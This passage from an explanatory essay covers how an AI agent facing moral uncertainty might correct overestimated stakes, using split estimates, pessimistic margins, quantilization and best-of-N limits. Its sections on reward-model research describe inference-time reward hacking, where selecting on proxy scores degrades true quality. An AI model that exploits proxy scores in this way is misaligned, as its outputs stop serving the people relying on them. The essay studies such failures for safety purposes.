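| Use of the estimates | Best hypothesis chosen | Expected disappointment |
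|---|---|---|
| Choose and value by one estimate | 73% | 0.54 |
| Choose by one, value by the other | 73% | 0 |
| Choose and value by their average | 83% | 0.27 |

If the agent had a third estimate, it could use the average of the other two to choose an option and the third to estimate that option's value. This would give it the better choices without the disappointment.

If errors are multiplicative, averaging the logarithms makes more sense. Estimates of 1,000 and 100 then combine to about 316, and the agent still chooses B. The second estimate would have to be below about 36 to change the choice. With an ordinary average, no positive second estimate could change it, because the result would always be above 500.

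Neither method removes errors that both estimates share. Suppose the two estimates share half the variance of their error for each hypothesis. Averaging them then cuts the typical error by only 13%, and averaging an unlimited number of such estimates would cut it by only 29%. If the agent instead uses one estimate to choose and the other to value what it chose, half of the inflation remains. Two estimates from the same AI model might share even more of their error.

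Reinforcement learning provides an example of the split. In Q-learning, an agent updates its estimate of an action's value using the highest estimate among the actions it could take next, so its estimates become too high. Van Hasselt's Double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates, learned from different data. At each step it updates one set, using that set to pick the best next action and the other set to value it. Van Hasselt found that Double Q-learning converged faster than Q-learning. The method works because the agent keeps receiving rewards from which it can learn both sets of estimates, but an agent estimating moral stakes receives no such feedback.

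### Pessimistic estimates

The agent could instead mark down each estimate according to how unreliable it is. If σ is the standard deviation of the error in the logarithm of the estimate s, and k is the safety margin in standard errors, the hypothesis's weight becomes

p × s × e^(−kσ).

In the running example, σ is 0.3 for the common hypothesis and 2 for the rare one.

| Margin k | Weight of the common hypothesis | Weight of the rare hypothesis | Action |
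|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 | 50 | B |
| 0.9 | 7.3 | 8.3 | B |
| 1 | 7.0 | 6.8 | A |
| 1.64 | 5.8 | 1.9 | A |

The choice changes at a margin of about 0.98 standard errors. One standard error is a familiar round number, but nothing about the two hypotheses makes it a better margin than 0.9. The agent no longer has to choose a prior, but it has to choose a margin instead, which is equally hard to justify.

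A fixed margin is also a crude correction for the optimizer's curse. If errors are normal, the expected overestimate is 0.85 standard errors for three equally weighty hypotheses and 1.54 for ten. Subtracting one standard error slightly overcorrects in the first case and leaves more than a third of the overestimate in the second. If the margin is subtracted on the log scale and all the standard errors are equal, it multiplies every weight by the same factor, so it never changes the choice, whatever the credences.

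When the errors differ in size, the rule neglects hypotheses whose stakes may be large but are poorly known. At a margin of one standard error, the rare hypothesis determines the choice only if its estimated stakes are at least about 1,040. If σ were 4 instead of 2, that threshold would be about 7,700. A theory that gives weight to insects or to the distant future could therefore be overruled in almost every decision, even if its stakes are as large as they seem.

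This kind of pessimism can also make an agent less cautious. Suppose an agent has substantial credence that an action would seriously harm animals, but is very unsure how bad the harm would be. Scoring the harm at the low end of its plausible range makes the agent more willing to act. To be cautious, it would have to use the high end, and then poorly known stakes would dominate again. The rare hypothesis, for example, has a weight of about 370 at one standard error above its estimate.

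### Quantilization

Even with corrected estimates, an agent may do better if it does not always take the highest-scoring action. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed *quantilization*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes as a formal version of *satisficing*, or settling for a good enough action. The designers supply a base distribution they trust over possible actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks from it at random.

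Taylor shows that the expected harm from a quantilizer is at most 1/q times the expected harm from the base distribution, or ten times when q = 0.1. This holds because the quantilizer is never more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution to take any given action. The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* points out that the original result covers omissions from the utility function that can only make an action worse. The result also assumes that the people whose behavior forms the base distribution rarely make the mistakes that the utility function leaves out.

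In the running example, suppose people facing this choice take A 90% of the time and B 10%. The mixture ranks B first. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 samples from the top half of this distribution, which contains all of B's 10 percentage points and 40 of A's 90, so it takes B with probability 0.1/0.5 = 20%. If the rare hypothesis's true stakes are only 20, taking B loses 8.5. A maximizer always takes B and loses the full 8.5, while people lose 0.85 on average and the quantilizer loses 1.7, twice as much as people do.

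This protection sacrifices a lot of value if the estimate was right. With true stakes of 1,000, B is better than A by 40.5, and the quantilizer loses 32.4 of that on average because it usually takes A. If people rarely act on a hypothesis because they have never taken it seriously, a quantilizer will rarely act on it either.

The choice of q matters too. With q = 0.1, the agent would always take B, because B alone fills the top tenth of the distribution. The same can happen with thousands of actions, because overestimating the stakes of one hypothesis raises the scores of all the actions it favors, and these may make up the whole top tenth.

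MIRI also reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. The limit on how much more likely they can make a harmful outcome can grow with every choice. If an agent with q = 0.1 makes three separate choices, a harmful sequence of three actions can become up to 1,000 times as likely as under the base distribution. An agent that relies on the same mistaken judgment of stakes in thousands of decisions would soon lose most of its protection.

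*AISC team report* (AI Safety Camp, 2023) examines when *soft optimization*, the general name for methods like quantilization, makes sense. The team began with the intuition that uncertainty about goals is a reason to optimize less hard, but concluded that this is true only if the agent's beliefs about its true utility function are poorly calibrated.

Like Demski, the team think that Goodhart's law applies again when those beliefs are imperfect, though they hope that Bayesian reasoning still reduces the damage. They doubt that adding a prior over priors would help, since the agent's best approximation should already include everything it knows. They simulated an agent with imperfect beliefs that had "safe" actions, whose scores tracked their true values, and "unsafe" ones, whose scores didn't. The unsafe actions still caused Goodhart effects. The team had not yet tested whether soft optimization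 does better.

Their analysis also shows a possible drawback of soft optimization. Suppose an action consists of adjustable quantities, losses grow with the square of the distance from the best action, and the base distribution is roughly uniform nearby. With two quantities, 10% of the actions a quantilizer may take have losses at least 90% as large as the largest allowed. With a hundred, 99.5% do, so the agent almost always takes an action that barely qualifies. The team are unsure whether real choices have this geometry.

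### Limits on selection from work on reward models

Research on language models has produced more finely adjustable limits on best-of-N, which returns the highest-scoring of N answers. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) bounds how far the chosen answer falls short of a good one. One part of the bound shrinks roughly as 1/N, because a larger set is more likely to contain a good answer. Another part grows as √N, because errors in the scores are more likely to determine which answer is chosen from a larger set.

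Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, makes high-scoring answers more likely without always taking the top one. It multiplies an answer's original probability by

(r − λ)/β,

or by zero if this is negative. Here r is the answer's score, β sets the degree of pessimism, and λ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Once N is large enough for a given β, the guaranteed level of performance doesn't fall as N grows.

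In tests with the language model Phi-3-Mini, the pessimistic method had higher average accuracy than best-of-8,192 in 8 of 12 combinations of task and reward model, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. Huang and colleagues tuned β but not N, which favored their method. The method helped most clearly when the reward model was poor. With the smallest reward model, on grade-school math, best-of-N reduced accuracy by 5.6% relative to the original language model, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%.

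To apply the rule to stakes, suppose again that people take B 10% of the time, and let β be 10. As long as both actions keep a positive probability, the agent takes B with probability

0.1 + 0.09 × (B's lead over A)/β.

In the running example, B's lead is 40.5, so the agent takes B 46% of the time. If it estimated the rare hypothesis's stakes at 2,190 or more, the lead would be at least 100 and the agent would always take B. The method therefore needs an upper limit on the scores and a value of β suited to the size of the errors. An agent that doesn't trust its prior over stakes may not know that limit or the size of its errors. The method also needs a base distribution that gives good actions a reasonably high probability.

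In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) look for the point at which stronger selection stops helping. They prove that for a broad class of selection methods, including best-of-N, the average true quality either moves in one direction as selection gets stronger or reverses direction once. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the turning point by comparing scores with true quality on a sample of answers.

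One experiment used a reward model whose scores were accurate except among the top 5%, where better answers scored lower. With about 50 or more answers to choose from, a tuned method that favors high scores without always taking the highest gave about 10% higher average quality than best-of-N, which always takes the highest. In tests with trained reward models, some scores always conflicted with true quality, and in those cases the best setting was to ignore the scores.

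HedgeTune needs true scores for its sample, but only once. For stakes, a panel could supply them if designers defined the true stakes as the panel's verdict. HedgeTune also replaces scores with percentiles, and the percentile of a stakes estimate wouldn't tell the agent whether one hypothesis has two or a thousand times the stakes of another. The agent would therefore have to apply the algorithm to the actions' totals. Gui and colleagues' remedy, which sets a limit on N using half of the data and checks it on the other half, also requires known outcomes.

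*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) avoids the need for true scores by adjusting how strongly it favours high-scoring answers, based on the distribution of scores for each question. When many scores lie close to a fixed maximum, which the paper calls heavy-tailed (not the term's usual meaning), an answer's weight rises linearly with its score, much as in InferenceTimePessimism. When high scores are rare, the weight rises almost exponentially, which is closer to best-of-N. At one setting of the method, an answer with a score of 1 is 148 times as likely to be chosen as an equally common answer with a score of 0.5 under exponential weighting, but only 1.8 times as likely under linear weighting.

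In Hsu and colleagues' experiments, best-of-N eventually chose worse answers as N grew, while fixed pessimism stopped improving early. The adaptive method reached higher true quality than fixed pessimism and avoided best-of-N's decline. But Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of the tail can be very noisy with fewer than 50 answers, and an agent rarely has 50 value hypotheses. The measure also describes the scores and not their errors, so it can't distinguish truly large stakes from overestimates.

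An agent with few hypotheses may score thousands of actions, but its errors in stakes are not independent across those actions. If it overestimates the stakes of one hypothesis, the total for every action that hypothesis favors will be too high, so the agent can learn little about whether that estimate is right by comparing more actions.

### Waiting for more evidence

If B is irreversible and the agent can postpone it, the agent may be able to learn more about the stakes first. Suppose it thinks the rare hypothesis's true stakes are 100 with probability 70% and 1,000 with probability 30%. If it acts now, it should take B, which has an expected value of 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 50 = 18.5, compared with 9.5 for A. If it could learn the true stakes before acting, it would take A when they are 100 and B when they are 1,000, for an expected value of 0.7 × 9.5 + 0.3 × 50 = 21.65. Waiting is worthwhile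 if the delay reduces the value of both actions by less than about 15%.

Imperfect evidence is worth much less. A study that identifies the true stakes 90% of the time is worth 1.62, compared with 3.15 for a perfect study. At 80% accuracy it is worth 0.09, and below about 79% it is worth nothing because the agent would take B whatever the result.

Evidence about the facts can change the agent's choice even if the moral part of the estimate remains uncertain. Suppose half the variance of the rare hypothesis's log error comes from the count and the duration, and the agent learns both exactly. The standard error then falls from 2 to about 1.4. If the estimate stays at 1,000, an agent that applies a pessimistic margin of one standard error now prefers B, by 12.2 to 7.0, where it previously preferred A. Waiting for evidence can therefore strengthen or weaken the case for a hypothesis with high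 estimated stakes.

If the main source of error is the conversion between moral theories, though, the agent gains little relevant evidence by waiting, and a year spent studying hens keeps them in their current housing for another year. The agent has to judge how much that year matters using the same stakes estimates it doesn't trust, and an overestimate can make waiting look unacceptable. The calculation above also relied on probabilities of 70% and 30% for the true stakes, which are themselves a prior.

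Learning more helps an AI system only if its values can change in response. *AISC team report* notes that an agent may have no reliable way to update its beliefs about values after deployment, and that its behavior then depends heavily on the prior its designers gave it. Such an agent gains nothing by waiting unless people can use the time to learn more and correct it.
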